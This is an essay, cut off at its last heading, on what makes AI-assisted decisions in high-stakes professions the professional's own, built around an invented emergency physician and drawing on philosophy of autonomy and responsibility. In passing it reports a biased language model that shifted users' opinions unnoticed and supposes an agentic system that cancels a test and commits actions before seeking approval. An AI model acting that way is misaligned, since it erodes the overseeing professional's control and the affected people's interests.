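# Human Agency and Professional Authorship as Design Goals for AI in High-Stakes Work

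## What does it mean for a professional to be the author of AI-assisted work?

Professional authorship means that a professional's own reasons shaped a decision or document and that the professional can answer for it. It matters most in high-stakes work, meaning work for which a trained person answers and in which an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or rights. Doctors, judges, lawyers and social workers do such work, as do city planners, whose decisions have legal and social consequences. For that reason, *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) treats augmenting professional judgement, rather than replacing it, as the aim of AI in planning offices. Professionals could sign work without being its author long before computers, since judges have clerks and consultants have junior doctors. AI software increases this separation between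 signing and authorship because it can supply the summary of the evidence, the recommended course and the finished text before the professional has formed any view.

In an invented case, a 54-year-old man comes to an emergency department at night with chest pain, and a physician must decide whether to send him home. His electrocardiogram and first blood test for heart damage are normal. The hospital's AI system has used his record to produce a one-page summary, an estimate that his risk of a heart attack or death within thirty days is 1.5 per cent, a recommendation to discharge him, and a first-person discharge note that gives the reasons. The summary omits the triage nurse's note that the pain came back when he walked to the toilet. The physician, who has eleven other patients, reads the summary, looks at the risk estimate, clicks "accept" and signs.

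### Deciding, having the final say, feeling in control, answering

When a physician discharges a patient without AI software, she ordinarily works out what to do, has the final say, feels in control of the process, and can explain the decision afterwards to the patient or a coroner. Each of these can occur without the others, but because they usually occur together, people can easily take one as proof of the rest, and in particular take a signature as proof that the signer made a decision.

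Making a decision means settling a question for reasons one has weighed, while having the final say requires only the power to stop the thing from happening. The physician in the case has the final say but has weighed very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) offers a political parallel in which a leader holds office with no real power to decide, as when an army dictates what legislation a president must approve. The parallel is imperfect because nobody threatens the physician and she could have said no, but she received only one page and one number. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes this subtler effect, in which an operator stays responsible for the final decision while the system shifts attention, confidence and responsibility in ways that shape the operator's judgement.

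The separation can also go the other way. Suppose a junior doctor examines the man, asks about walking, and concludes that he should stay for a second blood test. If a consultant then approves the plan from the doorway without discussion, the consultant has had the final say, but the junior has made the decision.

The design of a workflow does not settle who made a decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human who acts as a "gate", without whom the process yields no decision, from one who acts as a "switch", who can redirect a process that runs without her. A physician is a gate if a patient's discharge waits for her click. She would be a switch if the system discharged low-risk patients by default unless she objected within ten minutes. The paper also raises an awkward question about the person who monitors and deliberately does not intervene. If the physician has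 examined the patient, agreed with the recommendation and let the default run, she seems to have decided as fully as anyone could, even though her conduct looks the same from the outside as that of a colleague who was asleep.

The common phrase "human in the loop" is of little help here because its meaning varies. A hospital that promises a human in the loop could mean either of two quite different arrangements. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* uses the phrase for an arrangement in which the decision requires the human. The city-planning paper uses it for one in which the AI does the task alone and passes exceptions to a person. That paper prefers "AI-in-the-loop", where the expert remains the primary actor and uses the AI as an aid.

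Psychologists distinguish the feeling of agency, a background sense of "I did that", from the judgement of agency, a conscious conclusion after the event that one caused the outcome. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) tested both in people who instructed a computer to act. It measured the feeling through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they are. Participants estimate the interval, and a shortened estimate indicates agency. In the first experiment, which ran online, participants pressed either the spacebar (a general instruction) or one of four arrow keys (a specific one), and the computer responded by speaking a command in a synthetic voice. The second experiment used a game to make the outcome more meaningful and also asked participants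 to judge their agency.

Participants felt agency over the computer's immediate response to their instruction but not over the final outcome. They still judged that they had caused that outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. These results come from keypresses and a game, so the size of the effect in an emergency department is unknown. They are useful because they show that feeling and judgement can differ even in a task simple enough to leave little doubt about who had done what.

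People can also feel in control when they are not. Didion and colleagues recount an experiment by Wegner and others in which a participant in a smock kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter, standing behind, reached forward through the sleeves. Many participants felt that they were controlling the experimenter's arms, especially when a voice told them in advance what the hands would do next. A physician who reads a recommendation seconds before agreeing with it may be in a similar position, although nobody has shown this by that method. The opposite error also occurs. In earlier work by Coyle and others, high levels of computer assistance lowered people's sense of agency even when the assistance helped them reach their goals. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) treats the sense of autonomy as fallible and distinct from autonomy itself. A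 staff survey that asks clinicians whether they feel in control therefore measures that feeling but not their authorship.

Answerability means being the person others can properly ask why a decision was made, and being able to explain it. A professional can be the right person to ask and still be unable to answer. *Becoming, Doing, Being* (Bell and Rogers, 2025) cites cases in which Australian lawyers mistakenly filed case law that AI tools had fabricated. In one case, a regulator then changed the conditions on the lawyer's right to practise. A court can properly ask such a lawyer why he relied on those precedents, and he has no good reply because they do not exist. The emergency physician would be almost as badly placed if the man had a heart attack at home and his family asked why she had let him go, because she could do little more than read the note back to them.

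Other people can be answerable for a decision without having any other element of authorship. A department head who approved the software may have to account for the discharge, even though she had never heard of the patient, could not have stopped it and felt nothing about it. By contrast, a cardiologist who settles the matter in two sentences over the phone has made the decision, but her name appears nowhere the family would look.

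### Agency, autonomy and authorship

Agency is the capacity to act intentionally, for reasons, and to affect what happens. The link between intention and reasons is part of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception of action, which goes back to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On their view, one event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. For example, a person who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar turns on the light intentionally but alerts the burglar unintentionally. Likewise, the physician exercised agency when she clicked, but she signed for more than she did intentionally. She intentionally discharged a patient with a low risk score, but not a man whose pain had returned on walking, because she did not know that about him.

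Autonomy, or self-government, is more demanding because it requires acting competently on values and judgements that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual conditions into competency, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which often includes the capacity to reflect on one's desires and values and endorse them. A physician too exhausted to reason would fail the competency condition. An alert physician who treats 1.5 per cent as an acceptable risk only because the screen shows it in green has a problem with authenticity. Both could still be autonomous in general, since a person can govern her life but fail to govern one part of it, as in the encyclopedia's example of the addicted smoker.

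Laitinen and Sahlgren call the autonomy of machines functional autonomy, the capacity to operate without outside control, and they ascribe it even to robot vacuum cleaners. Human autonomy also includes the ability to assess reasons and to pursue what one considers valuable. Its opposite is heteronomy, which means being governed by something other than oneself. One of Kant's examples was blind obedience to authority, without a view of one's own.

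The simplest map of these ideas comes from a white paper by researchers at Delft University of Technology, van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Design for Human Autonomy*. Its editor, Udo Pesch, distinguishes three conceptions of autonomy:

- Agency is an empirical description: people have the capability to make intentional decisions and control their own actions.
- Freedom is a political imperative: people should be able to make choices without external interference.
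- Responsibility is a moral demand: people need to be able to give reasons for the choices they made.

Applying the map to the discharge raises three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the physician meant to send the man home, which is a fact about her. The second is whether anything outside her determined that choice, which depends on the software, the hospital and the queue of patients. The third is whether she can give reasons, which only a conversation with her would reveal.

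These distinctions are a convenience, and other writers draw them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraints, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires and values behind the act are one's own. In the white paper itself, Kars Alfrink's chapter follows the philosopher Carina Prunkl in treating agency and authenticity as the two conditions of autonomy. "Interference" also describes the physician's case poorly, since nobody interfered with her. The worry is that a system, an employer or another outside power may determine a judgement that ought to come from her own assessment of reasons. Freedom from that kind of external determination needs more explanation than freedom from interference. Responsibility needs a fuller account too, because professionals owe reasons to particular people. *The Illusion of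 Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* presents the patient's side, where what matters is not only the quality of the physician's judgement but also whether the person subject to it keeps the opportunity to understand and question the decision.

Professional authorship draws on all of these. The professional's own reasons must have helped shape the decision, though how much is a hard question, and she must be able to answer for it. She need not have been right. A physician who examines the man carefully, hears about the walk to the toilet, misjudges what it means and sends him home is still the author of that mistake. The physician who clicked "accept" did not author the decision, even if it was a good one and the man is well a month later.

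### What a profession adds

Professionals are expected to answer for the authorship of their work, unlike many other people who make consequential choices with software, because of what a profession is. Bell and Rogers describe the legal profession as a bargain with the state. Members undergo long training and master specialised knowledge, which they apply to individual cases with a high level of discretion. They also accept standards of competence and ethics and a duty to keep the public in mind. In exchange, they receive a protected field of work, money, standing and membership of a community. The profession controls entry through qualifications and licences, and can discipline or expel members. In theory, the bargain includes independence from managers and commercial pressure, but Bell and Rogers add that scholars now regard this independence as an aspiration that depends on circumstances.

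Van de Poel and colleagues take two questions from the philosopher Joel Anderson that fit licensed occupations well: how does a person gain autonomy in a given setting, and what does that autonomy then give them? Anderson's example is the driving licence. The physician's years of training and her licence earned her the authority to discharge patients on her own judgement. If she routinely relays the software's judgement instead, she is using that authority without supplying the judgement it was given for.

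Researchers who study workplace learning call this wider capacity professional agency. *What is agency?* (Eteläpelto, Vähäsantanen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how education and the social sciences use the concept of agency and proposed a version for working life. By its definition, individual professionals or communities of professionals exercise agency when they "influence, make choices, and take stances" on their work and professional identities. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) applies this definition to software engineers working with AI. *Emerging conceptualisations on professional agency and learning* (Eteläpelto, 2017) adds that professionals exercise agency in and through the material and social conditions of their work, which can support or constrain it.

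This definition of professional agency is broader than authorship. A physician who helped choose the system's risk threshold, argued for showing the nurse's notes on the same screen, and refuses to use the system for patients it handles badly is exercising professional agency, even on a night when she accepts every recommendation. Meeting this definition does not establish whether she was the author of any one discharge decision. Conversely, a colleague might reason carefully about each patient but have no influence over the tool that frames that reasoning.

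### Recommending, drafting and acting

The software in the case recommends and drafts, which are two different kinds of involvement. A third kind is acting over several steps.

A system that recommends is called decision support. It gives a professional information, estimates or recommendations for a decision that the professional formally makes. The 1.5 per cent figure and the advice to discharge are examples. The physician can compare a recommendation with her own view, if she has one.

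Drafting gives software a larger part in stating the professional's reasons. Bell and Rogers list drafting, editing and summarising among the uses of generative AI in law, and add that such models produce text without engaging in a reasoning process. A discharge note is supposed to record why the physician acted. When the software writes "I considered cardiac causes and judged the risk to be low", the sentence may misstate what she thought even if every medical fact in the note is correct. The summary is hard to classify as either drafting or recommending, because it is generated text but affected the decision that followed by leaving out the walk to the toilet.

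An AI agent carries out several steps of a task by itself, using tools, between points of human review. Feng and colleagues contrast generative AI, which gives programmers an output to act on, with agentic AI, which executes actions itself while the programmer mainly reviews, approves or rejects the changes. They propose asking, at each stage of a task, who holds decision authority and who is answerable for the reasons. One final approval cannot answer those questions for all the earlier stages. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI has made does not by itself establish control over what that thing does.

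In an agentic version of the chest-pain case, the system might cancel the second blood test because the first was normal, book a clinic appointment, send a prescription to the pharmacy and release the bed, then ask the physician to approve the discharge. She would still make the final decision, but keeping the man in the hospital would mean reversing four actions, and she would not have the result of the test most likely to have changed her mind.

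## When is a professional's judgement free from external determination?

The idea of freedom from external determination goes back to Kant. He described the will as a kind of causality that belongs to rational living beings, and freedom as its ability to take effect without outside causes determining it. This definition is negative because it specifies only what must be absent, and Kant thought it unfruitful as an explanation. He derived a positive sense of freedom from it. Causes work according to laws, so a free will must also have a law, and if nothing outside supplies that law, the will must give it to itself, which is the literal meaning of autonomy. Kant identified this self-given law with his principle of morality, which is to act only on maxims that could also hold as universal laws.

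Kant was writing about morality rather than clinical judgement, but both senses carry over fairly well to the emergency physician. In the negative sense, neither the software's recommendation nor pressure to free a bed may decide the matter for her. In the positive sense, she needs a rule of her own to judge by. She could want every emergency physician to follow the rule "Discharge a patient when the risk is low and nothing in the history or examination counts against it". She could not want them all to follow "Discharge whoever the screen marks as low risk when the department is full", because a physician's signature would then no longer show that anyone had assessed the patient.

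No professional's judgement is free from all outside influence. A physician's idea of a low risk comes from medical school, clinical trials, national guidelines and the senior colleagues who corrected her, and she would be dangerous without these influences. In *Safeguarding Autonomy*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) accept that nobody can have full autonomy in practice, since it would mean total control over every part of one's life. They aim instead for people to decide when they give up autonomy and in what form. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that some limits hardly matter. They borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which having to stop at a red light interferes with a driver without really violating his autonomy, whereas restricting his religion is a serious matter.

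Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that Kant counted arbitrary choice, made without considered reasons, as a form of heteronomy (external determination), along with blind obedience. A physician who ignored the evidence to be independent would therefore be no freer than one who blindly obeyed an AI system. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* goes further and argues that self-government always depends on the capacity to govern well ("orthonomy" means right rule). On that view, a physician needs skills such as reading an electrocardiogram to govern herself as a physician, so learning them does not limit her autonomy.

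This still leaves the problem of telling good influences from bad ones, since a guideline, a software recommendation and a bribe all come from outside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of autonomy think social influence is compatible with self-determination. Those who hold a relational view even regard a person's relationships as part of the self that decides. But philosophers of autonomy disagree about what makes an influence one's own.

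### Endorsing an influence, and how the endorsement came about

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that someone has free will when the desires that move them to act are the ones they want to be moved by, and when this match is not just luck. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wants not to want it, so his will is unfree.

On this view, a risk score can influence the physician's judgement without making her unfree, as long as she wants it to. Suppose she missed a heart attack last year and has admitted too many patients since. She has read how the score works and endorses its influence because she wants it to correct her. A colleague who clicks "accept" all night and dislikes himself for it does not endorse the score's influence on him.

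Dworkin (1981) similarly proposes in *The Concept of Autonomy* that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and assimilates them to herself. This deals with the objection about training, because an influence's outside origin no longer matters if the physician has made it her own. But an outside power can also produce the endorsement. For example, a sales presentation that showed only the software's successes might lead a whole department to endorse it wholeheartedly.

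Dworkin therefore adds that the process of identification must itself meet constraints, which he calls procedural independence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists what these exclude: internal obstacles such as psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. The entry also notes that such a theory must spell these conditions out, which is difficult. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes Dworkin's requirement that no influence make the process of identification "in some way alien to the individual". This repeats Kant's word "alien", the very word that needed explaining. Vice also argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy.

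John Christman instead looks at the person's history. Suppose two physicians both accept a 2 per cent risk of a heart attack when they send a patient home. One settled on that figure after months of arguing about missed cases at weekly meetings. The other began her career at 1 per cent and drifted upwards over two years because the software coloured everything below 2 per cent green. Both endorse the figure today, so Frankfurt's account does not distinguish between them.

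Christman considers a person autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) extended the account to values, character traits and other psychological states, so it can cover a professional's risk threshold. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) regards this attention to how a desire developed as a crucial advance on the theories of Frankfurt and Dworkin.

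The second physician's threshold is therefore her own only if she would have accepted the rise had she noticed it happening. She must judge this by her current standards, which the drift may also have changed, so records of her earlier decisions would be better evidence than her present opinion.

### The physician whom the hospital would have overruled

Another approach starts from the principle of alternative possibilities, which states that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* notes that until about fifty years ago, both sides of the debate over determinism usually took this principle for granted. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that it is false.

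Frankfurt begins with a man called Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons and is then threatened with something terrible unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, he is not responsible. But he might instead take the threat seriously enough that it would have moved him had he decided otherwise, and still act only on his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks Jones's responsibility is then unaffected, because coercion excuses a person only when it explains what she did.

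A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the punishment. Frankfurt therefore changes the example. A man called Black wants Jones to act in a certain way but prefers not to reveal his involvement. He will intervene (by hypnosis, say, or by manipulating Jones's brain) only if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, but everything happened as it would have without Black.

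A hospital can come close to Black's position. Suppose a 34-year-old woman arrives with chest pain after a week of coughing. The physician reproduces the pain by pressing on the woman's ribs, checks that walking does not bring it on, reads the normal electrocardiogram herself and decides to send the woman home. The software also recommends discharge. Unknown to the physician, the hospital has told its bed managers to cancel any admission that contradicts a low risk score, without speaking to the doctor. If the physician had wanted to admit the woman, the woman would have gone home anyway.

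On what philosophers call a source account, freedom or responsibility depends on where an action actually came from, not on what else the person could have done. The physician's judgement was free in this sense because it came from her examination and her reasoning, and the hospital's policy played no part in it. Accepting this does not require a position on determinism. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) shows that even someone who thinks determinism would rule out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control. In any case, if determinism did take away freedom, it would do so for all physicians, whether or not they used software.

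The case differs somewhat from Frankfurt's. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a common reply to his example, which is that Black needs some prior sign that Jones is about to decide otherwise, and Jones could have refrained from giving that sign. Jones therefore keeps a "flicker of freedom". The physician keeps much more. She could have reached the opposite judgement, written it in the record and told the patient, but she lacked the power to put it into effect.

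An exact copy of Frankfurt's example would need software that detects from the orders a physician opens that she is about to admit a patient, then shows a message so persuasive that she always changes her mind. When she discharges a patient for her own reasons, the message never appears, so Frankfurt would still call the decision hers.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom leads to a different verdict on the hospital. He holds that a person is unfree when someone else dominates her, meaning that they can interfere in her choices at will, without having to consider her interests or opinions. She is unfree even if they never interfere. The standard example is a slave who can do as he likes all his life, but only because his kindly master allows it. Santoni de Sio's *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* has a chapter on algorithmic domination and the freedom of workers.

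By this standard the physician is not free, even though she agreed with the recommendation and nobody interfered, because she decides by permission. She would still not be free if she agreed with the software a hundred times in a row for excellent reasons, although on a source account all hundred judgements would be hers.

Someone can have the power to overrule the physician without dominating her. A consultant who overrules a junior doctor after hearing her reasons, and who must defend the change if she complains, has power over her but cannot use it at will. The hospital's policy is objectionable because it applies without anyone hearing the physician or answering her.

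I think both verdicts are right. Her judgement was free in the sense the source account describes, although her position in the hospital was unfree in Pettit's sense. In practice, though, domination makes it hard to establish where a judgement came from. Frankfurt concedes that it would be very difficult for anyone to know whether the threatened Jones acted on the threat, on his own reasons or on both.

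Some American doctors already work under a threat of this kind. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted to them. It screens the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers bought for a pet. Doctors who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled "overprescribers" and may lose their licence or face prosecution. A doctor who refuses an opioid may be acting only on good medical reasons, but the patient cannot easily tell, and after a few years under this threat the doctor may not be sure herself.

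### Autonomy within one field of work

The accounts so far treat outside influence as coming from a person or an institution, but software can also determine a judgement without anyone intending it. Buijsman and colleagues explain this using a theory of domain-specific autonomy, which is the capacity for self-governed action within a particular field of skill or expertise. A physician can lose this autonomy at work while remaining fully in charge of the rest of her life. Its two components are skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and authentic value-formation, which is the capacity to form values and preferences in that field that are genuinely one's own.

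AI threatens professional competence mainly because its failures are hard to notice. People usually focus on the task and notice a tool only when it breaks, as when a broken shovel looks and feels wrong. Radiologists learn to see when a patient in an MRI scanner has stopped holding their breath, and they pause the scan because they know the image will be poor. AI systems usually give no such warning, even though they become less reliable on cases unlike their training data. A confidence rating does not solve this, because tiny changes to an input can make a system produce a badly wrong output with high confidence.

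Users therefore cannot tell when to rely on the system and when to stop and think. Buijsman and colleagues treat this as a failure of metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking. The summary that left out the man's pain on walking looked like a complete one, so the physician had no cue to doubt it. Its error carried into her decision, and the software thus determined her conclusion even though nobody had coerced or manipulated her.

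Authentic values are under threat because they may shift without the person noticing. Buijsman and colleagues propose as a minimal condition that a person must in principle be able to notice a change in her values, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. This condition is close to Christman's requirement, and it gives a reason to worry about the physician whose threshold drifted from 1 to 2 per cent.

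The evidence for such shifts is suggestive at best. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased one way or the other. Their posts and later opinions leaned towards the model's side. Only 10 per cent detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent when it contradicted that view. In another experiment, by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased system kept making more errors when they worked without it.

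Vicente and Matute's result seems to me to be about competence rather than values, since what participants inherited was an error in reading images. They also did only one unaided task afterwards. Buijsman and colleagues postulate that small shifts add up to a lasting change in a professional's values, but neither experiment followed anyone long enough to show this.

### Are some losses of autonomy harmless?

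Buijsman and colleagues accept some losses of domain-specific autonomy. A coder who gives up some ability to code alone may be no worse off if the coder and an AI assistant together now produce better code. Few people mind that calculators have weakened their mental arithmetic. Buijsman and colleagues consider losses of decision-making, and of control over one's values, much more serious.

The calculator example is convincing because calculators are very reliable, their serious failures are easy to spot, and most people learned some arithmetic before they depended on one. A physician who can no longer work out a risk score by hand is in much the same position, if she still knows which findings the score includes and which it leaves out.

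I find the coder example less convincing, and Buijsman and colleagues themselves give a reason later in the paper. They say coding will still matter when machines write most of the code, because it gives people the insight to judge whether code is effective and to diagnose problems. A coder who has lost that insight cannot tell whether the joint product has improved. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) raises a related doubt about whether people can take responsibility for, and feel ownership of, output that goes beyond their own know-how.

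Better joint performance is also the wrong measure of autonomy. A physician using software might miss fewer heart attacks than she did alone, which is good for patients but does not show that she still decides which risks to take on their behalf. If the software sets the threshold and she no longer thinks about it, she has suffered one of the losses that Buijsman and colleagues consider serious, and no one could detect it from the improved figures.

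Whether a professional's judgement is free also depends on whether she agreed to give up a skill in exchange for the software's help. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues distinguish forced over-reliance, where people must use a system to avoid exclusion, from passive over-reliance, where overconfidence or weariness leads them to stop acting for themselves. A physician's over-reliance is forced if her hospital hides the raw electrocardiogram behind the software's interpretation and passive if she has stopped opening it, and in neither case has she decided to give up the skill of reading it.

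Some losses of skill are harmless, but fewer than the examples suggest. A loss is harmless when the professional can still tell when the tool has failed, the lost skill was not part of making the decision, and she would accept the exchange if she saw it clearly. Losing the ability to add up a risk score meets these conditions, but losing the ability to notice that pain on walking matters does not.

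### A test of whether the reasons made the difference

A hospital can look for a pattern in a physician's judgements, even though it cannot observe her thinking directly. A usable test is whether her judgement would have changed if the relevant reasons had been different while the AI's output stayed the same.

A professional's judgement *J* depends on the reasons *R* that bear on the case and on the AI's output *O*, so *J* = *f*(*R*, *O*). Suppose a different set of facts, *R*′, calls for the opposite decision. If her judgement would be the same given *R*′ and the same output, so that *f*(*R*′, *O*) = *f*(*R*, *O*), the reasons made no difference to it.

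The physician who clicked "accept" fails the test because she was responding to a page that would have looked the same whether or not the man's pain had come back when he walked. She would have discharged him either way. The physician who examined the coughing woman passes because she would have wanted to admit the woman if walking had brought on the pain, even with the same low score. She passes even if the software influenced her, and the low score may well have reassured her, as a colleague's opinion would.

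The test has to apply to the judgement the physician records, before any bed manager acts on it. Otherwise every doctor in a hospital that overrules dissent would fail, including those who reasoned well. The changed facts also need to be ones that a competent colleague would treat as decisive and that the output omits. Almost anyone would notice a more obvious change, such as the patient collapsing. Nobody can rerun a single discharge, so the evidence has to come from a series of simulated or comparable cases.

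A physician can also be unresponsive to reasons because of something unrelated to AI, such as exhaustion that would lead her to discharge anybody at five in the morning. To find out whether the software is responsible, the hospital also has to keep the facts fixed and change the output. The software is determining her judgement if it changes with the output, but something else is if it changes with neither the facts nor the output.

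The test takes her standards as given, so it cannot detect drift in her values. The physician whose threshold rose to 2 per cent may pass by responding carefully to every fact about every patient, even though she picked up that threshold from the colour of a screen.

The test gives the wrong answer when trusting a reliable source is itself the right reason. The physician relies on the laboratory for the blood test that shows heart damage. If the blood had been different but the laboratory had still reported the same number, her judgement would have been the same, so she fails the test. But she has done nothing wrong, and nobody wants her to repeat the analysis.

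The remedy is to apply the test to her reasons for trusting the source. A good physician would stop relying on the number if she learned that the sample was damaged, or if the number made no sense for her patient, and laboratories help by reporting damaged samples. She could defer to an AI system in the same way, and the judgement would still be her own, if she knew where the system was reliable and could tell when a patient fell outside that range. Without failure signals she often cannot tell, and then her trust would stay the same whether or not it was warranted.

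## What does a professional owe to the people a decision affects?

A physician's judgement can be entirely her own and still leave the patient with a fair complaint. Suppose she examines the man with chest pain and reasons carefully, but tells him only that he can go home. He does not know why or whom to ask if the pain returns, and he has had no chance to correct her mistakes. Her judgement is free from external determination, which concerns where a judgement comes from. She also has a relational responsibility to particular people, who may ask her for reasons and receive a reply.

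### Why no professional decides alone

Some feminist philosophers once rejected autonomy as a masculine ideal because it seemed to require repudiating the relationships that many women valued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* points out that treating autonomy as incompatible with being a woman denies women the social and political advantages of counting as autonomous. Later feminists therefore tried to rehabilitate the idea. The essays in Mackenzie and Stoljar's *Relational Autonomy* (2000) deny that autonomy is inherently masculine and use the feminist criticisms to rethink agency, identity and moral responsibility.

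Theories of relational autonomy hold that self-government depends on relationships with other people. On a modest version, relationships help cause autonomy. For example, a physician can judge chest pain for herself because senior colleagues once taught and corrected her. A more ambitious version makes good social conditions part of what autonomy is, so a physician whose colleagues never take her seriously lacks autonomy, whatever she thinks in private. Critics object that the ambitious version invites paternalism, because if oppressed people are not autonomous, others may feel entitled to decide for them. This is a danger for patients and welfare clients, who are often poor, ill or dependent when they meet a professional.

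Even the modest version makes the idea of a lone decider seem implausible, and *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* gives another reason to reject it. Authority over one's choices includes normative powers, such as the power to consent, which change what other people may or must do. These powers depend partly on others recognising them. A physician who orders an admission has not exercised her authority if the bed manager treats the order as a suggestion. Similarly, a patient who refuses to leave has not exercised his authority if the staff take his refusal as a sign of anxiety.

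In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships make someone a person. They prefer "respect for persons" to "respect for autonomy" because the first principle covers communal ties as well as individual choices. In a hospital, this could mean that a physician owes more people an explanation. A patient who makes medical decisions with his wife and brother may want them in the room when the physician gives her reasons.

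### Attributability, answerability and accountability

The word "responsible" covers several relations between a person and what she did. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in 1996, and David Shoemaker later distinguished answerability from both. *Owning Decisions* uses all three terms to discuss AI decision support.

An action is attributable to someone when it expresses who she is as an agent, including what she values. She is answerable for it when others can sensibly ask her for the reasons that justify it. She is accountable when others may blame or punish her for misconduct. Blame and punishment are fair only if she knew what she was doing and had control over it.

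The three kinds of responsibility apply differently to the physician who clicked "accept". Sending home a man whose pain returns when he walks is barely attributable to her, because it doesn't reflect any view she holds about such pain. Signing without opening the nurse's notes may well be attributable to her, since it shows how much she cares about checking. She is answerable to the man's family either way. Whether a regulator should discipline her depends on further facts, such as how easily she could have opened the notes and whether anyone had told her that the summary could leave things out.

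People can therefore ask a professional for reasons without accusing her of wrongdoing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) sets out the replies open to someone who is answerable. She can justify what happened, denying any fault, or excuse it, admitting the fault but showing that blame would be unfair. She can also argue that she did not cause the harm, or that her role did not require her to guard against it. If none of these replies applies, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise.

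Philosophers disagree about whether the physician owes an answer when she did nothing wrong. Suppose she takes a full history, repeats the blood test, finds nothing and discharges the man, who then dies of a condition that nobody could have detected that night. On Shoemaker's account, she is answerable only if the death reflects her judgement in a way that means she ought to review how she deliberates. Her deliberation needs no revision, so she has nothing to answer for. Kiener replies that she also had an earlier opportunity to respond to the reasons against such a death, because she could take precautions against deaths of that type before the man arrived. He concludes that answerability can be strict, meaning it holds regardless of fault.

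Kiener's view fits professional life better. The man's widow could reasonably expect a conversation, even if the physician can only describe what she checked and why those checks were enough. But Kiener's argument depends on professionals having a real opportunity to take precautions. A physician who did not choose the software, could not change its settings and never learned how it fails had little opportunity to guard against its errors.

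### Explanations for the patient as well as the operator

Coeckelbergh (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that AI should be explainable to the people a decision affects as well as to the operator, whom advocates of explainable AI usually have in mind. He assumes that only humans can be responsible agents, and starts from two Aristotelian conditions for responsibility, that the agent has control over the action and knows what she is doing.

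AI makes both conditions, control and knowledge, harder to meet. Control is divided among the many people who contribute to an outcome, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Coeckelbergh adds a problem of "many things" and stresses that control extends over time. The chest-pain discharge involved a vendor's engineers, a hospital's IT staff and a physician, along with a record system, a risk model and a summary template, and some of the relevant choices were years old. Knowledge is harder to meet because a physician who does not understand the risk score does not fully know what she is doing when she relies on it, which is the familiar reason for giving her an explanation.

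Coeckelbergh adds that responsibility is a relation to another person. He calls this person the "patient" of responsibility, in any field and not only medicine, and holds that the patient may demand reasons for decisions made with AI. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* notes that this resembles Shoemaker's answerability, which also gives a role to the person who demands the answer. The physician therefore needs one explanation for her own use and another that she can give to the man.

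These explanations may have to be quite different. A chart of the variables that raised the score might help the physician decide whether to trust the score but be of no use to the man. Salloch and Eriksen (2024) think, in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, that a patient may need to learn only that the system finds patterns in data that experts have classified, or that its designers set it up to avoid missing cases. They count such an explanation as successful if it establishes trust. This standard is too low, because a misleading explanation can also establish trust. If the man is entitled to demand reasons, a better standard is whether the explanation allows him to object. Telling him that the summary lists pain only at rest would meet this standard, since he could correct that at once.

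Salloch and Eriksen cite research by van der Veer and others in which patients valued explainability in healthcare less than professionals often assume, especially when it was weighed against accuracy. They respond that such findings rest on a single, fixed idea of explanation, such as an account of the causal factors behind a diagnosis. A patient who doesn't want that account may still want to know whether the doctor agreed with the software.

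Baum and colleagues analyse the patient's entitlement using a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Certain people hold a power over the answerable person, which means they can place her under an obligation to respond by asking. They hold this power because her role exists partly to protect their interests, so the obligation remains even when no technical answer is available. When the man asks his question, the physician still owes him her own reasons for relying on the model, even if nobody knows how it arrived at 1.5 per cent.

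### Knowing what one is doing without looking

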